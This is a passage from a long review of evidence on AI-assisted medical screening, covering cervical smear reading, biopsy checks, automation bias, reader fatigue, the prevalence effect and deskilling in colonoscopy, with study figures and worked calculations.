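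A miss can occur because the software clears an abnormal slide or selects the wrong fields, or because the cytoscreener looks at abnormal cells and judges them normal. Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues (2011) compared these causes in *MAVARIC*, a trial of 72,837 women in Greater Manchester. Staff read 24,566 smears only by hand and the other 48,271 both by hand and with one of two devices. When there were two readings, doctors acted on the worse result, so each reading could reveal disease that the other had missed, but not disease that both had missed.

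*Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology (MAVARIC)*, by Kitchener, Blanks and colleagues, found that machine-assisted reading detected 8% less CIN2 or worse than reading by hand (ratio 0.92, 95% confidence interval 0.89 to 0.95). If reading by hand finds 79% of this disease, as the researchers assumed, the devices lowered sensitivity by about 6 percentage points. Specificity rose by only 0.6%. The main benefit was speed, since cytoscreeners could read 60–80% more slides a day.

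In most of the missed cases, the device had shown the abnormal cells to the cytoscreener, but the cytoscreener did not recognise them. Many of these smears had only low-grade changes, which are easy to dismiss. Cytoscreeners may also have worked too fast, or found it harder to judge a few fields without the rest of the slide. The trial did not establish which explanation is correct.

Leaving the lowest-ranked slides unread would have missed a smaller share of disease than having people read selected fields. One device marked 22% of its slides for no further review, and these contained only 3.1% of the CIN2 or worse that the trial found. At the trial's overall detection rate, someone reading these slides would find about one case in every 500. Kitchener and colleagues advised against machine-assisted reading but considered the no-further-review option very reliable.

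Other studies of field-selecting devices are more favourable. Olthof, Kaljouw and colleagues (2024), in *Cost‐Effectiveness of Computer‐Assisted Cytology in a Primary hrHPV‐Based Cervical Screening Programme*, judge computer-assisted reading equal to manual reading overall, though results vary. The review *Digital Imaging in Cytopathology* reports that the devices reduce fatigue and improve job satisfaction, but MAVARIC's cytoscreeners generally found machine-assisted reading more monotonous and preferred to read by hand.

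### Re-screening negative smears in the United States

American laboratories must check for abnormal smears that their staff may have missed. The federal regulations in eCFR's *Title 42* require them to re-screen at least 10% of the cases that their cytotechnologists (the American term for cytoscreeners) call negative. A supervisor or an experienced cytotechnologist does this before the laboratory reports the results. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from women at high risk. If a woman later has a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the laboratory must also re-examine her negative smears from the previous five years.

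As in eye screening, rereading a random 10% of negative smears catches few individual misses. At MAVARIC's detection rate and the assumed sensitivity of 79%, reading 10,000 smears by hand would find about 162 cases of CIN2 or worse and miss about 43. That 10% would include only about 4 of the 43, and the second reader would probably miss some of those.

Re-screening finds more disease when laboratories choose smears by risk. Nearly all cervical cancer follows infection with human papillomavirus (HPV), and many programmes now test for the virus first and read smears mainly from women who have it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Cervical Cytology*. The College of American Pathologists wants the 10% sample to include negative smears from women with a positive HPV test, CAP Today reports. A laboratory that reads smears only from HPV-positive women has fewer slides and a higher rate of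 disease among them, so it could re-screen a larger share.

The American rules also limit how many slides a person may read. CAP Today's *FDA guidance* (2010) gives a daily maximum of 100. A slide counts as half if the person views only the selected fields, and as one and a half if they then search the whole slide. Someone who fully searches one slide in five could therefore read about 142 a day. The FDA, the American medical device regulator, warns that exceeding the limit puts the detection of cancer and precancerous changes at risk.

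New York State also tests whether people can use the devices well. The State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) requires laboratories to reassess a cytotechnologist's workload limit at least every six months, but every three months during the first year with a field-selecting device. In MAVARIC, cytoscreeners often failed to recognise abnormal cells that the device had found, which supports this extra attention.

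### Modern AI for smears

Newer systems show suspicious cells in an on-screen gallery. *Translational AI in whole-slide image cancer histopathology* describes one from Hologic that gained US approval in 2024. Review took 37 to 77 seconds per slide, compared with three to five minutes on the company's microscope system. Readers went back to the microscope for ambiguous cases.

A randomised trial led by Xue tested modern AI with four cytopathologists who had only one to three years' experience. They read smears from 1,920 women at four Chinese centres both with and without AI, in random order and four weeks apart. ReachMD's *Deep Learning Assistance Versus Manual Reading in Cervical Cytopathology* (2026) also gives results for the AI alone.

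| Who read the smears | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Cytopathologists alone | 71.3% | 85.1% |
| Cytopathologists with AI | 85.7% | 86.5% |
| AI alone | 91.8% | 84.0% |

The AI helped these readers greatly, but they must also have dismissed some of its correct findings. If one smear in ten were abnormal, readers with AI would miss about 6 more abnormal smears per 1,000 women than the AI alone, and raise about 22 fewer false alarms. Avoiding fewer than 4 false alarms per additional miss makes the human check look hardly worthwhile. However, the readings were judged against senior cytopathologists' opinions, not biopsies, so some of the "missed" smears may have come from women without disease.

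Experienced readers may contribute more, especially by removing false alarms. In *Deep learning enabled liquid-based cytology model for cervical precancer and cancer detection* (2025), AI and senior cytopathologists had similar sensitivity in community screening (87.8% and 85.4%), but the AI's specificity was lower (83.1% versus 90.1%). For every 1,000 healthy women, the AI would flag 70 more than the senior cytopathologists.

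When readers see the AI's output also matters. *Deep Learning-Assisted System Improves Practical Effects in Cervical Cytopathology Diagnosis* (Xue, 2025) compared four ways of reading 1,620 slides, using 108 cytopathologists. Without AI, their sensitivity was 66.2% and specificity 72.5%.

| When readers used the AI | Increase in sensitivity | Increase in specificity | Median time per slide |
|---|---|---|---|
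| Never | | | 200 seconds |
| After their own reading | 20.2% | 13.2% | 235 seconds |
| During their reading | 17.3% | 10.8% | 53 seconds |
| To sort slides beforehand | 16.7% | 22.3% | 130 seconds |

Cytopathologists found perhaps two or three more of every 100 abnormal smears when they read the slide before seeing the AI's opinion than when they saw it during the reading. Reading the slide first also took three minutes longer per slide, or about five hours per 100 slides. The cytopathologists preferred to see the AI's output while they read. A laboratory short of staff would probably choose the same, but it would lose some sensitivity and would not know what its readers would have decided alone.

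The evidence on slides that AI clears is less complete. In *The artificial intelligence‐assisted cytology diagnostic system in large‐scale cervical cancer screening*, a Chinese study of 0.7 million women, cytologists confirmed more than 99% of the smears that AI had classified as normal. This offers limited reassurance because most smears are normal. Even a 0.5% disagreement rate would mean 500 disagreements in every 100,000 cleared smears. The agreement rate also doesn't measure how often both the AI and the cytologists missed disease.

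Nitta and colleagues tested a system designed to read smears without human help, using 1,124 samples from four Japanese centres. It identified women with HPV better than human readers who counted even doubtful cells as abnormal, but slightly worse than readers who used a stricter definition. It also counted many abnormal cells on some slides that people had called normal. Among all the slides that people had called normal, those from women with HPV had more of these cells, which suggests that people had overlooked real changes. But HPV infection often clears without causing disease, so comparing the AI and the readers on HPV does not show how many precancers either would miss.

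### AI as a check after the pathologist's report

With biopsies, a laboratory can reverse the usual order and have AI check the pathologist. The pathologist reads the slides and reports the diagnosis without seeing the AI's output. The AI then reads the same slides and raises an alert if it finds signs of cancer not mentioned in the report. The pathologist looks again and decides whether to change the report. If the AI misses a cancer, the patient is no worse off than if it had not been used, as when AI is a third reader of mammograms.

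Pantanowitz and colleagues (2020) describe such a system for prostate biopsies at a laboratory in Israel. The AI assessed 11,429 slides from 941 cases. It raised 560 alerts for cancer and 90 for cancer of a higher grade. After 51 of the cancer alerts (9%), pathologists ordered more tissue slices or additional stains, and for two of these alerts they asked for a third opinion. The paper describes one cancer that the pathologist had missed and the AI found.

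Pathologists therefore dismissed 509 of the 560 cancer alerts, about nine in ten, just by looking at the slides again. These decisions may have been right, but as with the mammograms that arbitrators cleared in Stockholm, the figures don't show how many involved real cancers. The number of alerts also indicates how much work the check creates, even if most take little time.

A later test suggests that AI could find cancers that even a group of pathologists misses. Saraf, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, compared an AI system with the majority opinion of 11 pathologists on 150 prostate biopsy slides. The AI flagged all 109 cancers, while the majority missed two. It also flagged 3 of the 41 benign slides. If the AI had checked the slides the majority called benign, it would have raised at most five alerts, two of them for cancers.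 False alarms would make up a larger share of alerts in routine work, because almost three quarters of the test slides were malignant. Several of the researchers worked for the AI's maker.

The same AI would be much less useful for checking the grade of a cancer, which guides treatment. It matched the experts' grade exactly in only 57 of the 109 cancers. A pathologist who graded every cancer correctly would still get alerts on the other 52, and might soon stop taking them seriously. A laboratory should decide separately whether to use alerts for missed cancer and whether to use them for grading.

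A check after the report adds work, whereas AI that assists during the reading can save time. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Retamero and colleagues in which three pathologists looked for breast cancer in lymph nodes. AI assistance cut their average time per slide from 129 to 58 seconds. Their sensitivity rose from 81.2% to 93.2%, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, pathologists who use AI during the reading no longer form their opinion independently.

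### When the AI is wrong about a biopsy

Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification of liver cancer*, tested how 11 pathologists responded to an AI system's own errors. The pathologists had to distinguish two types of liver cancer on 80 slides. They chose parts of each slide for the AI to analyse, and it returned a probability for each type. Every pathologist read all the slides twice, at least two weeks apart, using AI for half the slides each time. This design avoids a weakness of those mammography experiments in which the session with AI always came second.

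| Slides | Accuracy without AI | With correct AI prediction | With wrong AI prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest tumours (grade 3) | 76.0% | 94.7% | 31.0% |
| Easier tumours (grades 1 and 2) | 91.7% | 98.2% | 65.4% |

On the hardest tumours, pathologists were right 76% of the time alone but only 31% of the time when they saw a wrong prediction, which is worse than chance. This gap exaggerates the AI's influence, because the 76% covers all the hard slides and the 31% covers only those the AI got wrong, which may have been harder for people too. Kiani and colleagues also compared readings of the same slides, and found that a wrong prediction cut the odds of a correct diagnosis to about a quarter. For a slide that pathologists would get right 76% of the time alone, that would mean about 44% with wrong advice.

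The effect was similar at all levels of experience, including among specialists. The group's overall accuracy was still slightly higher with AI (91.4% against 89.8%), though the difference could be due to chance. The AI was right on most slides, and its help on those offset the harm on the others.

In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) had eight pathologists read 115 throat biopsies with and without AI. With AI, they missed invasive cancer in 35 of 312 readings. In 19 of these, the AI had missed it too. All 19 came from six slides on which the AI had reported low confidence, and the less experienced pathologists did not heed this warning.

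The same pathologist had recognised the cancer without AI in only five of the 19 misses, so the AI cannot be blamed for all of them. The published figures imply that pathologists caught the AI's misses in 29 of 48 readings, or 60%. Another 15 cancers went undiagnosed because pathologists overruled a correct AI prediction, usually a high-confidence one. Mistaken overruling therefore led to more missed cancers than AI advice that demonstrably misled a pathologist.

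The AI still helped overall, raising pathologists' sensitivity for invasive cancer from 82.7% to 88.8% and reducing the number of cancers they missed from about 54 to 35. Telling pathologists to distrust the AI because of this study could therefore cause more missed cancers than it prevents. Laboratories would do better to advise them to take more care with low-confidence predictions and think harder before overruling confident ones.

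In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but the experts seemed to rely more heavily on wrong advice when hurried, and their estimates got worse. Estimating a percentage differs from deciding whether cancer is present, so the 7% may not apply to diagnosis.

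### Slides compared with mammograms

Disease is more common on slides than on mammograms. MAVARIC found CIN2 or worse in about 15 of every 1,000 women, compared with 5 to 9 breast cancers per 1,000 in the European programmes described earlier. Biopsies come from patients whose doctors already suspect something. Pathologists should therefore be less inclined to assume that a case is normal, but this may not protect them from accepting a plausible wrong answer. Kiani and colleagues' pathologists knew that every slide showed cancer and still followed wrong advice about which type it was.

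Pathologists can also get more evidence without calling the patient back, by cutting deeper into the stored tissue, staining it for particular proteins or reading the patient's history. Kiani and colleagues did not allow any of these, so their experiment probably overstates how often wrong AI advice would lead to a wrong final diagnosis of liver cancer. Stains can help with smears too. *Closing the Automation Gap* tested AI on smears with a double stain that marks two proteins linked to precancer, and found the AI as sensitive as people and more specific.

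Extra stains do not help with every diagnosis. Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues note that no stain distinguishes between the throat abnormalities in their study, so pathologists must rely on the shape and arrangement of the cells. Even when a useful stain exists, a pathologist will order it only if they are unsure. Wrong AI advice that agrees with their first impression may remove the doubt that would have led them to order it.

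Laboratories can sometimes learn of errors sooner as well, because a biopsy after an abnormal smear shows whether the smear reading was right. In Goyal's (2025) survey of American laboratories, 62.5% used serious disagreements between smear and biopsy to monitor their pathologists. But this feedback covers mostly positive smears, so verification bias still hides missed disease.

False alarms are therefore easier to correct in pathology than in mammography, because a disputed slide can get another test within days. AI misses are easier to correct only if something prompts the pathologist to doubt a normal result. A laboratory could provide that prompt by requiring a stain or a second pathologist whenever the AI's confidence is low or its result differs from the diagnosis. This would add considerable work, since the Israeli laboratory would have had to follow up all 560 cancer alerts instead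 of 51.

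## How attention and skill change over a session and over years

The experiments with wrong AI advice lasted only a few sessions, but a screening programme relies on the same people for hours each day and for years. Their ability to catch AI errors could change over that time in four ways:

- **Time on task:** readers may detect less as a session goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement.
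- **Rarity:** readers may miss more disease when they seldom see any, which is the prevalence effect.
- **Trust:** readers may check the AI less carefully, or dismiss it more readily, as they get used to it.
- **Unaided skill:** readers may get worse at reading without AI.

A programme needs to distinguish the effects of fatigue, low cancer prevalence and lost skill because the remedies differ. A break may refresh a tired reader, but it doesn't change how rarely cancer appears or restore lost skill.

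### Time on task

Research on the vigilance decrement began with radar operators in the Second World War, as Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*. Operators looking for submarines began to miss more after about 30 minutes, and those looking for aircraft after about 45. N. H. Mackworth then asked Royal Air Force observers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance also declined after half an hour, and Mackworth recommended limiting such work to 30 minutes. European aviation rules still limit how long airport staff may view baggage images without a break.

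Reading mammograms differs from watching radar in ways that could protect readers. A radar signal disappears if the operator misses it, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. Readers can also usually choose when to take a break.

In England, the two readers of a batch of mammograms normally go through it in the same order. If their attention fades, both will be least alert for the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues planned a trial in which the two readers would go through some batches in opposite orders, so that they would be freshest for different women (*Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, 2014).

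*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reported a trial of 1,194,147 women at 46 English centres. The two readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they went through the cases in opposite orders and in 0.87% when they used the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2 fewer to 4 more cancers per 10,000 women, which excludes the 5 more that the researchers designed the trial to detect. At most centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, but the result was the same at the 16 centres that hid it.

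However, the median batch was only 35 mammograms, and a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, so many readers may have finished before their attention faded. To study longer sessions, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues later combined batches that a reader had worked through without a break of at least 20 minutes. This analysis covered 1,069,566 women and 360 readers, and followed sessions for up to 200 mammograms, which took most readers more than two hours.

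Neither the number of cancers detected nor sensitivity fell significantly, even counting cancers diagnosed in the three years after screening. Readers became faster and recalled fewer women. Across two million women a year, the fall in recalls from 4.66% to 3.24% would mean 28,400 fewer proposed recalls, though arbitrators would have stopped some of them anyway.

*Does it matter for the radiologists' performance whether they read short or long batches* (Backmann, Larsen and colleagues, 2021) analysed 2,937,312 readings by 148 radiologists in the Norwegian programme. It found a similar fall in false positives, but also a small, statistically significant fall in cancers detected.

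| Mammograms since last break | England: proposed recalls | England: average reading time | Norway: false positives | Norway: cancers flagged per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (10th in Norway) | 4.66% | 74 seconds | 5.4% | 4.0 |
| 100th | 3.69% | 61 seconds | 4.6% | 3.8 |
| 200th | 3.24% | 55 seconds | 3.9% | 3.6 |

The two studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest. In England, the odds of detecting a cancer fell by an estimated 0.2% for every five additional mammograms, or about 8% over 200 mammograms, with a confidence interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. The Norwegian rate fell 10%, from 4.0 to 3.6 per 1,000, so the English data can't rule out a fall as large as Norway's.

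In the Norwegian data, radiologists flagged 7.2 cancers per 1,000 among the first three mammograms after a break, but only 3.8 per 1,000 after the 66th. Most of this gap probably had nothing to do with attention. Backmann and colleagues suspect that radiologists read suspicious cases first because radiographers or first readers had told them about those cases. For this reason, the researchers left the first three mammograms out of their main analysis. Anyone who repeats the analysis locally and includes them could mistake the effect of reading order for a decline in attention.

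### Stricter readers rather than worse ones

A reader who recalls fewer women over a session may have become worse at recognising cancer, or may simply want stronger evidence before recalling anyone. Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two with these formulas:

*d′* = *z*(sensitivity) − *z*(1 − specificity)

*c* = −½ [*z*(sensitivity) + *z*(1 − specificity)]

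Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve. A higher *d′* means the reader is better at telling cancers from healthy breasts. A higher *c* means the reader is stricter about whom to recall.

In Norway, radiologists had a sensitivity of 88.6% and a specificity of 94.8% at the 10th mammogram, and 84.8% and 96.2% at the 200th. These figures give a *d′* of 2.83 at the 10th mammogram and 2.80 at the 200th, which is almost no change, while *c* rises from 0.21 to 0.37. The radiologists had hardly lost any ability, but they had become stricter. (The sensitivities are too high in absolute terms because the study counted a miss only if the other radiologist had flagged the cancer.)

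Whether this shift does harm depends on how a programme weighs missed cancers against false alarms. Between the 10th and the 200th mammogram, a Norwegian radiologist flagged 0.4 fewer cancers and raised 15 fewer false alarms per 1,000 readings. That is nearly 40 fewer false alarms for each additional cancer missed, and the other radiologist might still have caught that cancer.

Breaks partly reverse the shift, so they also bring back false alarms. English readers proposed to recall about 5% of women at the start of a working day and 4.7% after a break of 20 minutes or more. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that programmes should let readers choose their own breaks and read up to 200 mammograms without interruption. This seems reasonable for ordinary double reading, although the possibility of missing cancers deserves more weight than they give it.

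None of these readers was checking AI, which limits how far the findings apply. Readers who need stronger evidence to flag a case as a session goes on should dismiss more of the AI's false alarms but catch fewer of the cancers it missed. The effect on missed cancers could be larger than the average figures suggest, because cancers that the AI misses tend to be subtle. Suppose a fresh reader catches half of them. If the reader's threshold then rises as much as it did in Norway between the 10th and 200th mammograms, the catch rate would fall to about 44%. The same rise would lower the catch rate for typical cancers by about 3 points.

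The pace of work matters too. In one study of 22 airport baggage screeners, described by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues, detection did not fall over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but it did when the rate was high. Software that encourages readers to clear a list quickly could create similar pressure, and PRAIM's radiologists already spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged normal. EDITH may show whether the English results hold when one of the readers is AI.

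### When AI sorting makes cancer rarer

Wolfe and colleagues described the prevalence effect in 2005 in people searching images for rare targets, and Evans and colleagues found it in mammogram readers in 2013. In a model by Wolfe and colleagues, the effect occurs because people stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before reporting a target, while their underlying ability stays the same.

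English and Norwegian readers changed in much the same way during a session, which makes it hard to separate the effect of cancer's rarity from the effect of time on task. Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal mammograms makes a radiologist expect cancer less in the next one. If so, the prevalence effect explains part of what looks like fatigue.

AI makes rarity more important because it sorts examinations by risk. The rate of disease in any pile is

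rate in the pile = overall rate × (share of all disease in the pile ÷ share of all examinations in the pile)

The table applies this to three arrangements described earlier. The MASAI rows assume that 87.1% of cancers get the top score, as they did in the Norwegian test of the same software version. The eye-screening rows use the north-east London results for EyeArt.

| Arrangement | Pile | Share of examinations | Share of known disease | One case in every |
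|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | Top score, two readers | 10% | 87.1% | 18 |
| MASAI | Lower scores, one reader | 90% | 12.9% | 1,100 |
| PRAIM | Not tagged normal | 41% | 98.8% | 64 |
| PRAIM | Tagged normal | 59% | 1.2% | 7,700 |
| Eye screening with EyeArt | Flagged | 48.5% | 98.2% | 4 |
| Eye screening with EyeArt | Cleared | 51.5% | 1.8% | 240 |

Overall, screening found cancer in about one woman in 160 in the AI groups of both MASAI and PRAIM. If a radiologist read 5,000 mammograms a year with PRAIM's software, it would tag about 3,000 as normal. At the rate found in PRAIM, the radiologist would see a cancer among the normal-tagged mammograms about once every two and a half years. In MASAI's lower-scoring pile, the same radiologist would see about four cancers a year.

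Every cancer that the AI tags as normal is in the low-risk pile, where the prevalence effect makes readers more likely to miss it. In the high-risk pile, the effect should help readers find more cancers, though they may also recall more healthy women. The radiologists in Stockholm whose test list was half cancers seem to have reacted this way.

It is partly rational for a reader to require stronger evidence before recalling a woman from the low-risk pile. Suppose a faint spot on an unsorted mammogram has a 10% chance of being cancer. In PRAIM, cancer was about 50 times rarer in the low-risk pile than in the whole group. If the spot's appearance were independent of the AI's score, its chance of being cancer would fall to about 0.2% in that pile, and recall would rarely be worthwhile. But the reader and the AI respond to many of the same features, so the true chance could be quite different.

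Searching less carefully is harder to defend if the programme keeps a reader to find the AI's misses. A radiologist who stops looking before reaching a suspicious spot never weighs the evidence, unlike one who sees the spot and dismisses it. A short break can't solve the problem, because cancer is just as rare when the reader returns.

If AI clears low-risk mammograms without a human reader, the remaining work becomes less monotonous. In PRAIM, people would then find one cancer per 64 mammograms instead of one per 160. This may improve their reading of those mammograms, but it can't help them find cancers in the mammograms they no longer read.

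### How trust might change over months

Readers' trust in the AI can change even if they aren't tired and the rate of disease stays the same, because they see its false alarms far more often than its misses. At the rates in the earlier worked example, someone reading 5,000 mammograms a year would encounter about 300 false alarms but only four misses. They would learn within weeks that many of the flags were false, but might not hear of a missed cancer for years.

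A year of such experience could make readers more sceptical of the AI's flags and more trusting of its "normal" results. Both reactions would be mostly correct, but they would also lead readers to dismiss some correct flags and accept some of the AI's misses, which are the two errors that matter most for detection.

The experiments with wrong advice can't show whether this happens, because they ended too soon. Records from live programmes cover longer periods, but other things change during them as well. In Hungary, reviewers recalled a larger share of the women the AI flagged in routine use than in the extended pilot. They may have come to trust the AI more, but the threshold and the number of reviewers had also changed.

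Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed the same 13 doctors before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured how much the doctors detected, not how often they followed the AI. Experienced doctors detected no more with AI than without it, and the researchers suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Some found its alert sound disturbing. If aversion was the reason, it lasted through months of use, but nobody tested this directly.

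To measure a change in trust, researchers would have to show the same readers comparable wrong advice soon after the AI is introduced and again months later. They would also need to test the readers without AI, because a reader who accepts more wrong advice the second time may trust the AI more or may have become less able to recognise its errors.

### Whether doctors lose skill: the Polish colonoscopy study

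The best-known evidence on loss of unaided skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI can help by marking possible growths on the live video.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The software was then on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give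 doctors time to get used to the software.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 (28.4%) before AI was introduced and 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The difference is 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower.

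In a commentary quoted by Healthcare in Europe, Omer Ahmad of University College London called this finding the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* treats it as only an early signal. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed that winter could have caused the drop.

The workload rose during the study, from 795 colonoscopies before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Poland had suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that doctors may have been more tired or had less time. The researchers had no data on how long doctors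 spent looking, which would have helped to test this. Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits.

In the months after AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, down from 28.4% before they had AI. Reliance on AI would not obviously lower detection while the AI is on, but a heavier workload or a different mix of patients could lower it both with and without AI. However, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance.

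The fall was also largest at the two centres with the highest detection rates beforehand. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed almost the same (0.062 and 0.063). If doctors did miss more growths, the additional ones were probably mostly less dangerous.

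If the effect is real, it also matters for trials of AI. Detection was lower in the months after AI arrived than in the months before, both with AI (25.3%) and without it (22.4%). Someone who compared only those two later rates would conclude that AI helped. Budzyń and colleagues warn that other colonoscopy trials may have overstated the benefit of AI in this way. The same could happen in a mammography trial if readers in the control group also use AI for part of their work.

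### Two studies that found no decline

Pedersen and colleagues designed their trial to test what happens when doctors stop using AI. Seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

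| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. Experienced doctors' odds of finding a growth were 7% lower after AI than before, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher, so a lasting loss as large as the 31% in Poland looks unlikely in this group, but a smaller one is possible.

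The inexperienced doctors' results are harder to interpret because these doctors were still learning. The first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, so normal improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of the seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. On this view, regular AI use changes how doctors look for adenomas, and the change fades once they stop using it. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) counts against this explanation. It covered a single centre where half the rooms had AI, so AI was in regular use alongside ordinary colonoscopy, as in Poland. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline over three years. However, natural improvement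 could again have hidden a loss, and the doctors may have used AI differently from those in Poland.

The Norwegian trial also used a different measure, counting only growths of at least 5 mm, so it would have missed a decline in how often doctors found very small adenomas. And because AI did not improve experienced doctors' detection, they may never have relied on it enough to become dependent on it.

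Together, the three studies provide little evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose skill after a few months with AI, though a temporary change in habits remains plausible. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of American health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI, but the survey did not measure skill itself.

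None of these studies involved screening images. A colonoscopist still performs the whole examination when AI is on, but a mammogram reader may lose much of their practice because AI takes over part of the reading. In CO-OPS, the median reader read 5,640 women's mammograms during the trial. If readings fell by 44%, as in MASAI, and the number of readers stayed the same, the median would drop to about 3,200, well below the English minimum of 5,000 a year. A service could keep its readers above the minimum by giving the work to fewer people, but it would then have fewer experienced readers if the AI had to be switched off.

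The three studies also can't show what happens to people who learn to read with AI from the start. A trainee who has always had AI may never fully develop a skill that an experienced reader who relies on AI may lose and regain. The inexperienced doctors in Pedersen's trial had each done at least 100 colonoscopies beforehand, so even they had learned the basics without AI.

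## Setting up the human check and keeping it working

A screening service can decide when readers see the AI's opinion, which cases they read and how it tests their work, although it can't change how rare cancer is. Researchers have tried some of these options on patients and others only in the laboratory, and a few are still proposals.

### When readers see the AI's opinion

Several programmes have let readers look at the mammogram before showing them the AI's opinion. MASAI's radiologists read each examination first without the AI's marks and then with them, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026). In PRAIM, alerts appeared only after the radiologist had called the mammogram normal, and in GEMINI, de Vries and colleagues hid the AI's opinion until the ordinary process had ended. The arrangement is therefore workable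 with patients, but the evidence comparing it with showing the AI's opinion earlier comes from laboratory studies, not from any of these programmes.

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output from the start, and others saw it only after entering a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, so they avoided some of its errors but also rejected some correct advice. They rarely changed their provisional answer when the AI's output differed. Answering first did not take longer overall. The timing made very little difference for life-threatening abnormalities, so its effect on suspected cancers could be small too.

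Having readers record an answer before they see the AI's doesn't stop the AI from influencing their final answer. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of X-ray reading, participants answered before seeing the AI's feedback. Their accuracy then rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. In the pathology experiment *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the share of tumour cells, then moved on average about halfway towards the AI's estimate. They seemed to give the AI's advice more weight under time pressure.

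Showing readers the AI's opinion only when they ask for it looks less promising. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, where 80 members of the public judged whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time, but participants asked for its answer on only 27% of pairs. They did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and no better overall. In screening, a reader who has not noticed a cancer has no reason to ask for the AI's opinion.

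The best choice for most services is to have readers record a judgement before they see the AI's result, mainly because this lets the service measure how well the check works. It is uncertain how much time this adds. Fogliato and colleagues found no increase, but the cytopathologists described earlier took three minutes longer per slide. The most likely failure is that busy readers enter a careless first answer because they know the AI's result will follow. Readers can also see the AI's result too early, for example through a "normal" tag in the worklist.

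Readers should also know that the opinion comes from AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers corrected 19.1% of the first reader's errors when they knew whether the first reader was AI or a colleague, and 13.6% when they did not. This is laboratory evidence, but labelling the AI's opinion takes almost no effort.

### Which cases get human time

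The sorting designs in MASAI and PRAIM use the AI's risk score to decide how a mammogram is read. A Dutch design also uses a measure of how certain the AI is. If the AI is certain, it decides alone whether to recall the woman; otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual, whatever its score. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) had proposed a similar division in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*.

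The measure of uncertainty that worked best was the entropy of the AI's estimate for the most suspicious spot. If *p* is the estimated probability of cancer, entropy is usually defined as

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

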